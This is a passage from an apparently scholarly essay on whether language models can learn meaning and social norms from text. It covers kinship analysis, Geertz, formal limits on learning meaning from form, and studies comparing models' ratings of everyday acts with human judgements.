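Wallace and Atkins recognized this difficulty four years before Burling's article. They called an analysis structurally real if it correctly predicts how people use the terms, and psychologically real if it also represents how speakers work out which term to use. They thought researchers could achieve a structurally real analysis but only approximate a psychologically real one. To get closer, they proposed asking speakers to define terms, sort them and reason about hypothetical relatives.

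In one of their tests of this kind, Romney and D'Andrade gave people three kinship terms at a time, from a set of eight for male relatives, and asked which differed most in meaning. The pairs that people most often left together differed in only one feature under Romney and D'Andrade's analysis, but sometimes in more than one under Wallace and Atkins's. Two later studies using other statistical techniques also supported Romney and D'Andrade's analysis.

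Other evidence suggests that there is no single answer. When Goodenough analysed English kinship terms in 1965, using himself as the informant, he found that he could think about them in two ways. In another study, people traced relationships step by step ("my mother's brother") instead of combining features. Horsten, who reviewed this work, judged the search for one psychologically real model inconclusive. Wierzbicka (1987) disagreed, arguing in *Kinship semantics* that analysts could find the terms' real meanings if they defined them with concepts that every language has a word for.

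Burling seems to have been right about usage alone, since the people who made progress against his objection did so by asking speakers for further judgements. A language model cannot question speakers while it learns from text. But people often write down their reasons for applying a word or a rule, which could rule out some of the alternatives.

### Winks and twitches

Clifford Geertz thought that the anthropologists were studying the wrong thing. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one in an involuntary twitch and the other in a wink, as a secret signal to a friend. A third boy makes the same movement to mock the second boy's clumsy wink, and later practises it at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement all four times. A "thin description" mentions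 only the eyelid, while a "thick description" includes what the movement means to the people involved, which Geertz considered the anthropologist's real subject.

Geertz directed the argument at Goodenough by name. Winking requires knowing how to wink, including what counts as a wink, but he denied that this knowledge is itself winking. In his view, a culture exists in what people publicly do and understand each other to be doing, not in rules inside their heads. He also remarked that "there is nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story", and did not accept neatness as a reason to trust an analysis.

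Geertz described a real case from 1912, in the highlands of Morocco. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. A traditional trade pact entitled Cohen to compensation, so he and a Berber sheikh seized the robbers' flock and negotiated with their tribe. The tribe recognised the seizure as a claim for damages and gave him five hundred sheep. The French, who had banned such pacts, suspected Cohen of spying for rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep. An observer who recorded only that armed men drove away a flock could not have told whether they were stealing it or claiming damages.

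The objection is more damaging to Goodenough's definition of culture than to componential analysis, which he never intended as a full account of meaning. In a 1970 letter quoted in Jones's *A Critique of Cognitive Anthropology* (1973), he called componential analysis "just a method" for describing one aspect of meaning, and complained that critics had deduced his views on culture from two or three articles. He had deliberately excluded the associations a word brings to mind, and his method is even further from covering what people do by using the word on a particular occasion.

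Text differs from Geertz's camera because a writer who reports that a boy *winked* has already decided that it wasn't a twitch. How much this helps a text-only learner depends partly on what a thick description is. Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, points out that for Ryle a thick description was a thin one with adverbial information added, whereas Geertz held that anthropologists only ever encounter competing interpretations. If Ryle is right, the learner needs writers to supply enough detail, such as "to mock his friend". On Geertz's view, it also needs accounts from more than one side. Geertz recorded the sheep story in 1968 from an informant who made Cohen the hero, and the French officers might have told it quite differently.

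### Five predictions for language models

None of these scholars made claims about machines. The predictions below about models that learn from text alone are inferences from what the scholars' methods recovered and missed. The predictions don't cover whether a model will act on a norm, because structural methods were designed to describe what people know.

1. A model should recover similarities among norms well. Harris's method was good at finding words with similar meanings, and people tend to see kinship terms as similar when they share features. Similar acts also tend to meet with similar approval, so a model should be good at estimating how acceptable people find an ordinary act.

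2. It may confuse opposites, and cases in which a small change reverses the verdict. *Uncle* and *nephew* differ in one feature, and the analysts confirmed such differences by asking speakers which uses were wrong. A body of text contains far fewer corrections than correct uses. This is probably the shakiest of the five, since modern models are much better than word counts at combining the meanings of words.

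3. The way a model organises norms internally will be underdetermined, meaning that the text will fit several arrangements equally well. Suppose it reads that people may not smoke in hospital wards, nurseries or classrooms. It could learn a rule about enclosed spaces or a rule about vulnerable people, and its answers would look the same until somebody asked about an outdoor playground.

4. A model will lose intent that depends on the situation, wherever the writer has left the situation out. It should do fairly well with novels, whose authors often explain what a character meant by a remark, and worse with a bare transcript.

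5. It will flatten differences between communities. Harris assumed a uniform dialect, which Labov disputed, and Goodenough based an analysis of English kinship on himself. The anthropologist P. J. Pelto suspected that Americans had several systems of kinship, perhaps varying with age and sex, and saw no reason why a society should need everyone to share one. A model trained on all their writing together will tend towards an average that may not describe any of them, especially where the text gives no clue to who wrote it.

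## What can be proved about recovering meaning from text?

The five predictions rest on an analogy between language models and methods that people once applied by hand. A proof can instead establish that a text lacks a piece of information, in which case no learner can get it from that text, however large the learner is. A proof that the information is there doesn't guarantee that real models will find it. Researchers have published both kinds of proof since 2020, and the results conflict less than their titles suggest, because they concern different kinds of meaning.

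### The octopus on the cable

*To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) traces the current debate to a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) then argued at length that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Form is whatever people can observe of language itself, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intents that people can use it to evoke. They also recognise a conventional meaning, which stays constant across all uses of the expression. Because both kinds of meaning connect words to something outside language, they conclude that a learner who sees only the words can learn neither.

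They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often used to say. A may well be satisfied, but only because A reads an intention into the message. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

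When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it produced the response "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice, so the story was a poor guide to how such systems would perform. One reason is that the octopus overheard only two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes survival manuals and many accounts of meeting bears. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text would help, and replied that people constantly form new intentions, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This assumes that a learner can only memorise, but the models that learned the structural rule for English questions clearly did more than that.

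Bender and Koller also cite evidence about how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from a recording. These findings are good reasons to think that children need interaction. They are weaker evidence about what text contains, since a child can fail to learn from a television programme even if the information is there.

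The reply that led to the proofs concerns computer code. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without seeing what any program does when it runs. They think expecting this model to run a program correctly would be absurd. But Michael and the linguist Christopher Potts pointed out that shared code contains unit tests, in which programmers write down what the code should produce. A test might set x to 3 and assert that x equals 3. A learner could work out what setting a variable does from enough of these assertions.

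Bender and Koller accept this, but say that the developers must first equip the learner to recognise and interpret unit tests, which would give it some access to meaning beyond the form. This doesn't seem right, because a model that predicts the next token after "assert x equals" does better if it gets the value right, even if nobody has told it what a test is. Ordinary writing contains similar assertions about norms, such as "It was selfish of him to light up in the nursery".

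### What a learner could get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much assertions could teach a perfect learner. They imagined an assertion oracle, a source that truthfully answers one type of question, which is whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in context } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

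Here $L$ is the language, $e$ and $e'$ are the expressions, and $\kappa$ is the text around them. This setup gives the learner more than real text would. Real text contains only the assertions that people wrote, some of them false, and a model in training can't ask for more.

The learner's task is to emulate the language. It can query the oracle any finite number of times, and must then produce a representation of each expression. A second program, without access to the oracle, compares two representations and decides whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner succeeds if these decisions are right for all expressions in all contexts.

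A learner can give expressions with equal values the same representation if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and goes down the list until an oracle confirms that one equals the target. That string's position in the list becomes the target's representation. The search stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "1+3", so they get the same representation. The search always ends because the target itself is on the list.

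Emulation can become impossible when an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages made up of tiny programs. Each program checks whether the number $n$ it contains is less than a hidden number $m$, which is fixed within each language and infinite in one of them. The learner has to represent "$n$ is less than $m$" and "true" so that a second program that compares these representations can tell for which values of $n$ the two expressions agree.

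Suppose that $m$ is infinite. The oracle then answers yes every time the learner asks whether the two expressions agree. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and the largest $n$ it has tried might be 1,000. It would have received the same answers in the language where $m$ is 1,001, so it would have produced the same representations. But for an $n$ of 2,000 the two expressions agree in the first language and disagree in the second, so the learner must be wrong about one of the languages. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because $m$ could still be a finite number larger than any $n$ the learner has tried. This is what Merrill and colleagues mean when they call emulation uncomputable.

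A norm can have the same structure. Suppose a household is happy for guests to stay for fewer than $m$ nights, but nobody mentions the limit. Reports that visits of up to ten nights went well are consistent with both a household that has no limit and one that would object to an eleventh night. Burling made much the same complaint about kinship analysis.

The example also shows that the theorem is little obstacle to ordinary learning. The theorem depends on an unlimited range of cases. If no visit lasts longer than a year, a learner that can choose its questions can find the limit in nine questions by halving the range each time. The theorem also requires the learner to be right in every context, but someone who wants to know what people think of a three-week visit can tolerate errors about forty-year visits. Dependence on context doesn't by itself make emulation impossible, since a learner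 that knows $m$ in advance succeeds easily.

Merrill and colleagues say they have not proved anything about natural languages. They expect natural languages to be harder, if anything, because the reference of a word like *that* can depend on what the speaker is pointing at. They add that, in their worst case, the learner would still fail even with an oracle for speakers' intentions. For norms, the result is probably most relevant to unusual cases, where few people have written anything and several rules still fit what they wrote.

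### How entailment shows up in probabilities

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a result much more favourable to text. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "Nobody may smoke in this hospital" entails "Nobody may smoke in this ward". People rely on entailment whenever they apply a general rule to a particular case, so a learner that couldn't recognise it could memorise rules but not apply them.

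The proof works because speakers have reasons for what they say next. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing new. "One is orange" is more natural. These preferences affect how often one sentence follows another, and the proof shows how to recover entailments from those frequencies.

They began with an unrealistically simple speaker, who chooses at random among the sentences that he or she believes, with stopping as one of the options. Write $p(xy)$ for the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$. For speakers like this, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

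$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

Suppose $x$ is "Smoking is banned throughout the hospital", $y$ is "Smoking is banned in the ward", and there are three equally common types of hospital.

| Type of hospital | Options for a truthful speaker | Probability of each option |
|---|---|---|
| Bans smoking everywhere | $x$, $y$, stop | 1/3 |
| Bans smoking only in the ward | $y$, stop | 1/2 |
| Allows smoking everywhere | stop | 1 |

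Only speakers in the first type of hospital can say $x$, and after saying it they are as likely to say $y$ as to repeat $x$. Both $p(xy)$ and $p(xx)$ are therefore $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3}$, or 1/27, and the test correctly shows that $x$ entails $y$. In the other direction, $p(yx)$ is also 1/27, but $p(yy)$ is 13/108, more than three times as large, because speakers in the second type of hospital can repeat $y$ but can't say $x$. So $y$ does not entail $x$. Someone could get both answers right from the frequencies alone, without knowing what a hospital is.

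Real speakers don't choose at random. Following Grice, the authors next considered speakers who try to be informative without going on too long. The probability that such a speaker produces a text $z$, given what the speaker believes about the world $w$, is

$$p(z \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(z; w) - c(z)\big)$$

where $I$ is the information the text gives the listener, $c$ is the cost of saying it (for example, its length), and $\alpha$ is the weight the speaker puts on being informative. Information that the listener already has counts for nothing. For these speakers the test becomes

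$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where the dollar sign marks the end of a text. The left side compares saying $y$ after $x$ with stopping after $x$. The right side makes the same comparison for someone who has just said $y$ and might repeat it. If the two ratios are equal, $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it is after itself, and so $x$ entails $y$. The cost of saying $y$ affects both sides equally and drops out.

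A later correction to the paper adds an important exception to this result. The two ratios can also be equal when $y$ very nearly contradicts $x$. A near-contradiction is almost always false but highly informative when it is true, and the two effects can cancel. The exception may be rare, but it resembles the trouble that distributional methods had with opposites, and with a norm it could mean confusing a ban with a permission.

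Merrill and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a perfect language model's probabilities determine a relation of meaning if and only if every difference in the relation makes at least one text more or less likely. This theorem is a formal counterpart to Bloomfield's point about meaning and form, and it also implies that a norm is in principle recoverable if it affects what people write at all. But the theorem gives no method for recovering the relation, and there might not be one that a computer could carry out.

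Even where the method is known, a corpus may be too small for it. The authors estimated that applying the test by simple counting would take about $10^{10}$ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the amount in the training data of the 2020 model GPT-3, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences, ten million times as many. A language model could do better than counting because it generalises to sentences it has never seen. The authors doubted that existing models would generalise well enough, partly because the test depends on the probability that a sentence is immediately repeated. People rarely repeat sentences this way, so training barely penalises a model for estimating that probability badly.

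### Real writers repeat themselves

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* They took pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailing or not, and calculated the test's score for each pair from the probabilities of models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. The scores distinguished entailing pairs from the others well above chance, though far from perfectly. Models that were better at predicting text also tended to distinguish them better. In one model that the researchers could follow through training, this ability rose sharply after about a billion tokens.

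On all the general collections of sentence pairs, entailed sentences were *more* likely continuations than the others. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts. According to the theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation because it is redundant. Results for specific constructions were mixed: sentences with *all* and *some* also contradicted the theory, while those with *and* and *or* followed it.

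To find out why, the researchers looked for sentences that already followed from the five before them. These made up about 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news stories. The researchers estimate that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 22,000 sentences. Some writers repeated themselves for emphasis, like the restaurant customer who complained of a lemon in the beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up or drew a conclusion. The researchers suggest that a conclusion is worth stating because it is easier to take in after an explanation, but they have not fully worked this out and can't yet say why some constructions behave differently. Errors in the models' probabilities might also be part of the reason.

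Real models do pick up some entailment from text, as the theory predicted, but the theory was wrong about how writers behave. The way writers actually behave may be more helpful for learning norms. One reviewer described watery oysters that tasted of salt water instead of seawater, and finished with "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." Most readers would have guessed that, but a learner that didn't know whether watery oysters are good or bad could learn it from the review. People who write about a rude guest or a selfish smoker also often state a verdict that most of their readers could have supplied, which gives a model many examples of conduct with judgements attached.

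### A ceiling on reading intentions

Entailment belongs to conventional meaning, so a learner can't use it to tell whether "You're not supposed to smoke here" is a reproach or a friendly warning. In August 2026, Cheng and Cotterell proved a limit on how well anyone can tell such intentions from an utterance alone (*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*).

They use three variables. $M$ is the meaning the speaker intends, $U$ is the utterance, and $C$ is the context, which includes everything except the current utterance. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. $H(M \mid U)$ is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains for somebody who knows the utterance, and $H(M \mid U, C)$ is what remains for somebody who also knows the context. The difference between them is, by definition, the information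 that the context adds, $I(M; C \mid U)$. Rearranging the definition gives

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first term on the right is ambiguity that even a listener who was present could not resolve. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is usually small, since people mostly understand each other. The second is the uncertainty that the context would remove, which remains for a reader who has only the utterance.

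The next step uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates uncertainty to errors. Suppose a learner guesses the meaning from the utterance and is wrong with probability $e$. If you knew the guess, you could find out the true meaning in two stages. You would first ask whether the guess is right. The answer is worth at most

$$H_2(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1-e) \log_2 (1-e)$$

bits on average. If the guess is wrong, you would then ask which of the other meanings is the true one. With $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible meanings, this answer is worth at most $\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)$ bits, and you need it only a fraction $e$ of the time. The uncertainty that remains after the guess therefore can't exceed the sum of the two. The learner worked out the guess from the utterance, so the guess can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. It follows that

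$$H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U) \le H_2(e) + e \log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)$$

If the left side is large, $e$ can't be close to zero. The same reasoning applies to anything a model computes from the utterance, including its internal representations, so a larger model or more training text would not help.

Take the remark about smoking, which may be a reproach, a piece of information, a warning or a joke. If all four are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits and a guess is right a quarter of the time. Now suppose that the exact wording reduces the uncertainty to 1.5 bits. The inequality becomes

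$$1.5 \le H_2(e) + 1.585\, e$$

The smallest $e$ that satisfies it is about 0.355, so no reader can be right more than about 64.5% of the time. If the previous page mentions that the smoker is standing next to a pram, and this reduces the uncertainty further, to 0.5 bits, the limit rises to about 92.5%.

A reader may do worse than the ceiling. With 1.5 bits of uncertainty left, a reader can reach 64.5% accuracy only if one meaning has that probability and the other three are equally likely. If the remark is a reproach half the time, a warning a quarter of the time and information the other quarter, the uncertainty is also exactly 1.5 bits, but the best guess is right only half the time.

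### Missing pronouns and shades of red

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the limit on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances each had one fixed meaning. A listener could learn nothing about the meaning from the other five without the context, but could identify it exactly with the context. The researchers varied how often speakers used each kind of utterance across six such languages, then trained small neural networks to guess meanings from utterances alone. No network beat the limit, and accuracy rose with it as the utterances became more informative. Because the researchers knew all the probabilities exactly, this was mainly a check that the mathematics worked as intended.

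The researchers also ran a test on real language, using Mandarin, whose speakers can leave out a pronoun that is obvious from the situation. After a dinner together, one person can ask the other the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" without saying *you*. The test used 904,996 short lines from television subtitles, with twelve possible pronouns. The speaker had dropped the pronoun in 20.3% of them. A simple baseline, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses *I*, was right 85% of the time. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was about 93%. Six language models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters scored below this ceiling, and none did much better than the baseline.

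These percentages look high because most lines contain the pronoun. On the lines without one, the baseline was right about a quarter of the time, and the ceiling is about two thirds. Cheng and Cotterell count only thirteen forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun, and appear to have calculated the ceiling from these, ignoring the rest of the line. "Have chewing gum?" is a question, which makes *you* more likely than *I*, and a model that used such clues well could in principle exceed the 93% ceiling. The models' failure to improve much on the baseline is better evidence that isolated lines contain few clues, although larger models might find more.

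The other real test used a game in which two players see the same three colours. One player describes a colour, such as "Darkish red", and the other has to pick it out. The researchers kept the 38,975 rounds in which the players succeeded, then used six models to estimate the colour from the description alone. An estimate counted as correct if it was within a distance of 0.2 of the actual colour, on a scale where each of the three dimensions of colour runs from 0 to 1. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and all six models stayed below it. Rough descriptions had been enough for the players because they could see the alternatives, and "Darkish red" identifies a colour if the other two are green.

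This ceiling is less secure than the one for pronouns. There are infinitely many shades, so Cheng and Cotterell divided the colours into groups around chosen reference points and applied Fano's inequality to the choice of group. They assumed that an estimate close enough to the true colour always falls in the same group, but if the true colour is near the edge of its group, even a very good estimate can fall in a different one. The proof for continuous meanings therefore has a gap, and the 70% is better treated as a rough estimate than as a limit. The proof for a fixed list of meanings, which covers the remark about smoking, doesn't have this problem.

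### How far the limit reaches

Cheng and Cotterell prove a limit on what a reader can tell from a particular utterance at the time of reading, whatever the reader learned beforehand. This is narrower than their conclusion that systems trained on form "learn provably impoverished representations of intended meaning". The same limit would apply to a native Mandarin speaker who saw only one subtitle, and to a model trained on video and human feedback. Three of the six models in the experiments had learned from images as well as text, but they did no better, presumably because they were not shown the television programme.

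Their definition of context also includes the earlier conversation, which is often in writing. Let $T$ be the part of the context that someone has written down and $S$ the rest. For a reader who has $T$ as well as the utterance, the same rearrangement gives

$$H(M \mid U, T) = H(M \mid U, T, S) + I(M; S \mid U, T)$$

The limit now depends only on what the *unwritten* part of the context would add. A long document can leave little to guess, which fits the fourth prediction, that models will read intent better in novels than in bare transcripts. Text messages between two flatmates are especially hard because both already know who smokes, who hates it and what happened last week. We can't work out mathematically how often writers leave such things out. Measuring that requires testing models on implied meaning and motives.

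Learning a norm also differs from reading one speaker's mind, because a learner can combine many uncertain readings into reliable knowledge of a shared standard. Suppose that a community either does or doesn't disapprove of smoking on balconies, and that a learner reads each writer's attitude correctly only 64.5% of the time. If its errors are independent, the majority view across 101 remarks will be right more than 99% of the time.

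However, the errors may not be independent. If people in some community habitually say "How brave of you" when they disapprove, a learner that takes this as praise will misread all of them in the same way, and seeing more such remarks will only make it more confident. It can correct the mistake if someone explains the habit in writing. Recovering a convention therefore depends on whether *any* text links the usual wording to what people mean by it, which is a much weaker requirement than having every writer explain their intentions.

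### Do the words of a language model refer to anything?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that a model's words mean anything. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Inferential meaning consists of relations between pieces of language, such as the inference from "She bought a car" to "She bought a vehicle". Referential meaning connects language to things in the world, or at least to another representation of them, such as a picture. Søgaard finds five established positions on whether language models have semantics and adds a sixth.

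| Position | Inferential meaning? | Referential meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Internal map | Yes | Yes, because the model's representations are organised like the things they stand for |
| Chain of use | Yes | Yes, because the model got its words from people who used them to refer |
| Feedback only | Yes | Only in chatbots that have learned from people's responses |
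| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through both internal maps and chains of use |

Søgaard counts Bender and Koller, along with the philosopher John Searle, among those who hold that models have only syntax. But models make good inferences about text they have never seen and are too small to have memorised most of their training data, so Søgaard suspects that defenders of this view mean to deny only that models have reference. That seems a fair reading of the octopus story, in which the octopus notices that some words are roughly interchangeable but can't pick out a coconut.

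The best evidence for an internal map comes from translation. Researchers can train separate models on two languages, without a dictionary or any translated text, and find that words with the same meaning occupy similar positions relative to other words. They can then extract a bilingual dictionary by aligning the two patterns. A similar method works between models of text and models of images. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations within one language. Bender and Koller had also considered translation, but concluded that accurate translation might not require understanding. The results are consistent with both views. Søgaard also calls this kind of reference "weak", because it connects a model's words to another representation and not directly to the world.

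Some argue that a word keeps its reference as it passes from one person to another through a chain of use, as names do. A man is called James because somebody named him that and other people picked it up, whatever anyone believes about him. Language models got the name from the same people, so perhaps their *James* refers to him too. Søgaard objects that this condition is too easy to meet. A model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would also have received its words from people, and few would say that it understood them.

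The view that reference requires human feedback faces a different objection. A model might already converse so well that feedback training leaves all its internal numbers unchanged. The model would then be identical before and after training, yet on this view it could refer to things only afterward. Søgaard thinks this is absurd. But on the combined view, a model's history also helps determine what its words refer to, so that view may be open to the same kind of objection.

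Inferential meaning is largely enough for most of what a learner needs to know about norms. Without having seen a ward, a learner can know that *forbidden* implies *not allowed*, that a ward is part of a hospital, and that people who break rules are likely to annoy others. Reference matters more for a word like *here*. Someone who understands every word of "You're not supposed to smoke here" still can't comply without knowing which place the speaker means. Søgaard leaves open whether patterns of occurrence can teach a model the special role of such words. A robot in a hospital corridor would certainly need more than text to apply them. An agent that arranges parties by email might not, because it may only have to match "here" to the right entry in a list of venues.

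## How well do language models predict what people find acceptable?

Predicting people's judgements is the easiest of the four achievements to test on real models. Researchers need a list of acts and ratings of those acts from both people and a model.

### Early signs of approval in text

*The Moral Choice Machine* (Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt that used word2vec vectors trained on news stories. It scored verbs by how much closer each one lay to a set of positive words than to a set of negative ones. *Murder*, *slander* and *torture* were among the fifty lowest-scoring verbs, but so were *rot*, *suppurate* and *miscount*. The top fifty included *brunch*, *picnic* and *snuggle*. The scores mix up what people approve of with what they find pleasant, since a suppurating wound is unpleasant but does nothing wrong.

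They then compared whole sentences, measuring whether the vector for a question such as "Should I murder?" lay closer to "Yes, I should" or to "No, I should not". These scores correlated with the word scores at 0.73, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. But both sets of scores came from text, so the correlation doesn't measure how well either matches people's judgements. *Rot* scored slightly lower than *murder* on the sentence measure.

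In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) compared people's moral judgments with scores from BERT, an early Google language model trained mainly on books and Wikipedia. They put verbs such as *love* and *steal* into questions such as "Should I steal?" and found the direction along which BERT's vectors for these questions varied most. Each phrase's position along this direction gave it a moral score from -1 to 1. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online.

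BERT's vectors distinguished *killing time* (0.4) from *killing people* (-1), which no method that looks only at the verb could do. But *eating meat* scored -0.6, the same as *stealing*, while the online participants' answers averaged 0.8. *Helping old people* scored only 0.1. The method also relied on the researchers' own sense of right and wrong, because they chose verbs that were clearly good, neutral or bad. When they used random verbs instead, the correlation with people's answers was moderate at best.

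### Delphi and its critics

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) concluded that models need explicit moral teaching. They trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. Delphi judged new situations correctly 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, which had no such training. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

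*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticised the whole project on the grounds that people continually revise their ethics through debate and dissent, which an average of existing judgements cannot replace. It also called Delphi an inconsistent model of how people *ought* to judge, disputing the claim that it merely described their judgements. These are strong objections to using Delphi as a moral adviser, and the public had sent its online demo more than four million queries. The objections matter less to whether a model can predict judgements, since a forecast of what people will say can be accurate even if those people are wrong.

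The claim that models need explicit teaching soon looked doubtful. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 sixteen rated examples and asked it to rate 464 scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.95, and checks suggested that it had not simply memorised the scenarios. It also did better than Delphi. However, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites later work in which Delphi substantially outperformed GPT-4. The two comparisons probably used different material, so neither shows which approach is better in general.

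A correlation of 0.95 is high, but a wide range of scenarios makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Suppose people's ratings are spread evenly from very immoral to very moral. A model that gave all the good acts one rating and all the bad acts another would already reach 0.87. GPT-3.5's ratings clearly made finer distinctions than that, but they could still be wrong about which of two bad acts is worse.

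Dillion and colleagues suspected that moral judgements might be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on obvious features such as intention, damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that moral psychology still needs human subjects. Dillion and colleagues had also expected models to supplement human participants rather than fully replace them.

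### GPT-4.5 and 555 everyday scenarios

Most everyday norms are less dramatic than these scenarios. Strimling and colleagues combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023 they recruited 555 people in the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Every scenario received about 40 ratings, so the average rating for a typical scenario had a standard error, or likely chance error, of 0.32 points.

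In May 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating of each scenario, and averaged its answers. A straight line fitted to these estimates accounted for 89% of the variance in the human averages. The estimates were closer to the group averages than any single participant's ratings were. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, which participants had to give, they were still closer than the ratings of 553 of the 555 participants.

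They repeated the test with three other models in August 2025.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants outperformed | Participants outperformed after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 explained 91% of the variance, more than GPT-4.5, even though its estimates were further from the human averages. It was slightly better at judging which acts people find more acceptable, but worse at estimating their exact ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82%, and its answers clustered around a few values, such as 2.35 and 7.85.

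### What the models got wrong

The next table gives some of the largest errors. A minus sign means that the model underestimated how acceptable people found the act.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | -4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | -3.70 | +1.62 | -4.08 | -1.51 |
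| Reading in class | 7.89 | -2.60 | -0.19 | -5.74 | -4.86 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | -2.73 | -2.08 | -2.75 | -2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |

GPT-4.5's largest error, about waving to a friend, seems to be a quirk of that model, but three of the four models made the error about reading in church. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb a service. A similar ambiguity may explain the errors about reading in class, which can mean doing the lesson or ignoring it. Mumbling usually has a negative connotation, but it may be the most considerate way to talk at the movies.

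A learner could probably do quite well on a grid like this by knowing only how acceptable each behaviour and how strict each situation usually is. It would make mistakes when acceptability depends on the particular pairing of behaviour and situation, as it does with reading in church. Strimling and colleagues didn't compare the models with such a learner, so it is unclear how much of the 89% these two averages would explain.

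The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some correlation is expected, because when a human average is too high by chance, every model's prediction will tend to seem too low. But the human averages have a standard error of 0.32, which should produce a correlation of only about 0.1. Strimling and colleagues interpret the rest as a possible limit of learning from patterns in text. Similar training data or similar human feedback could also have caused it.

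### Why beating every participant is easier than it sounds

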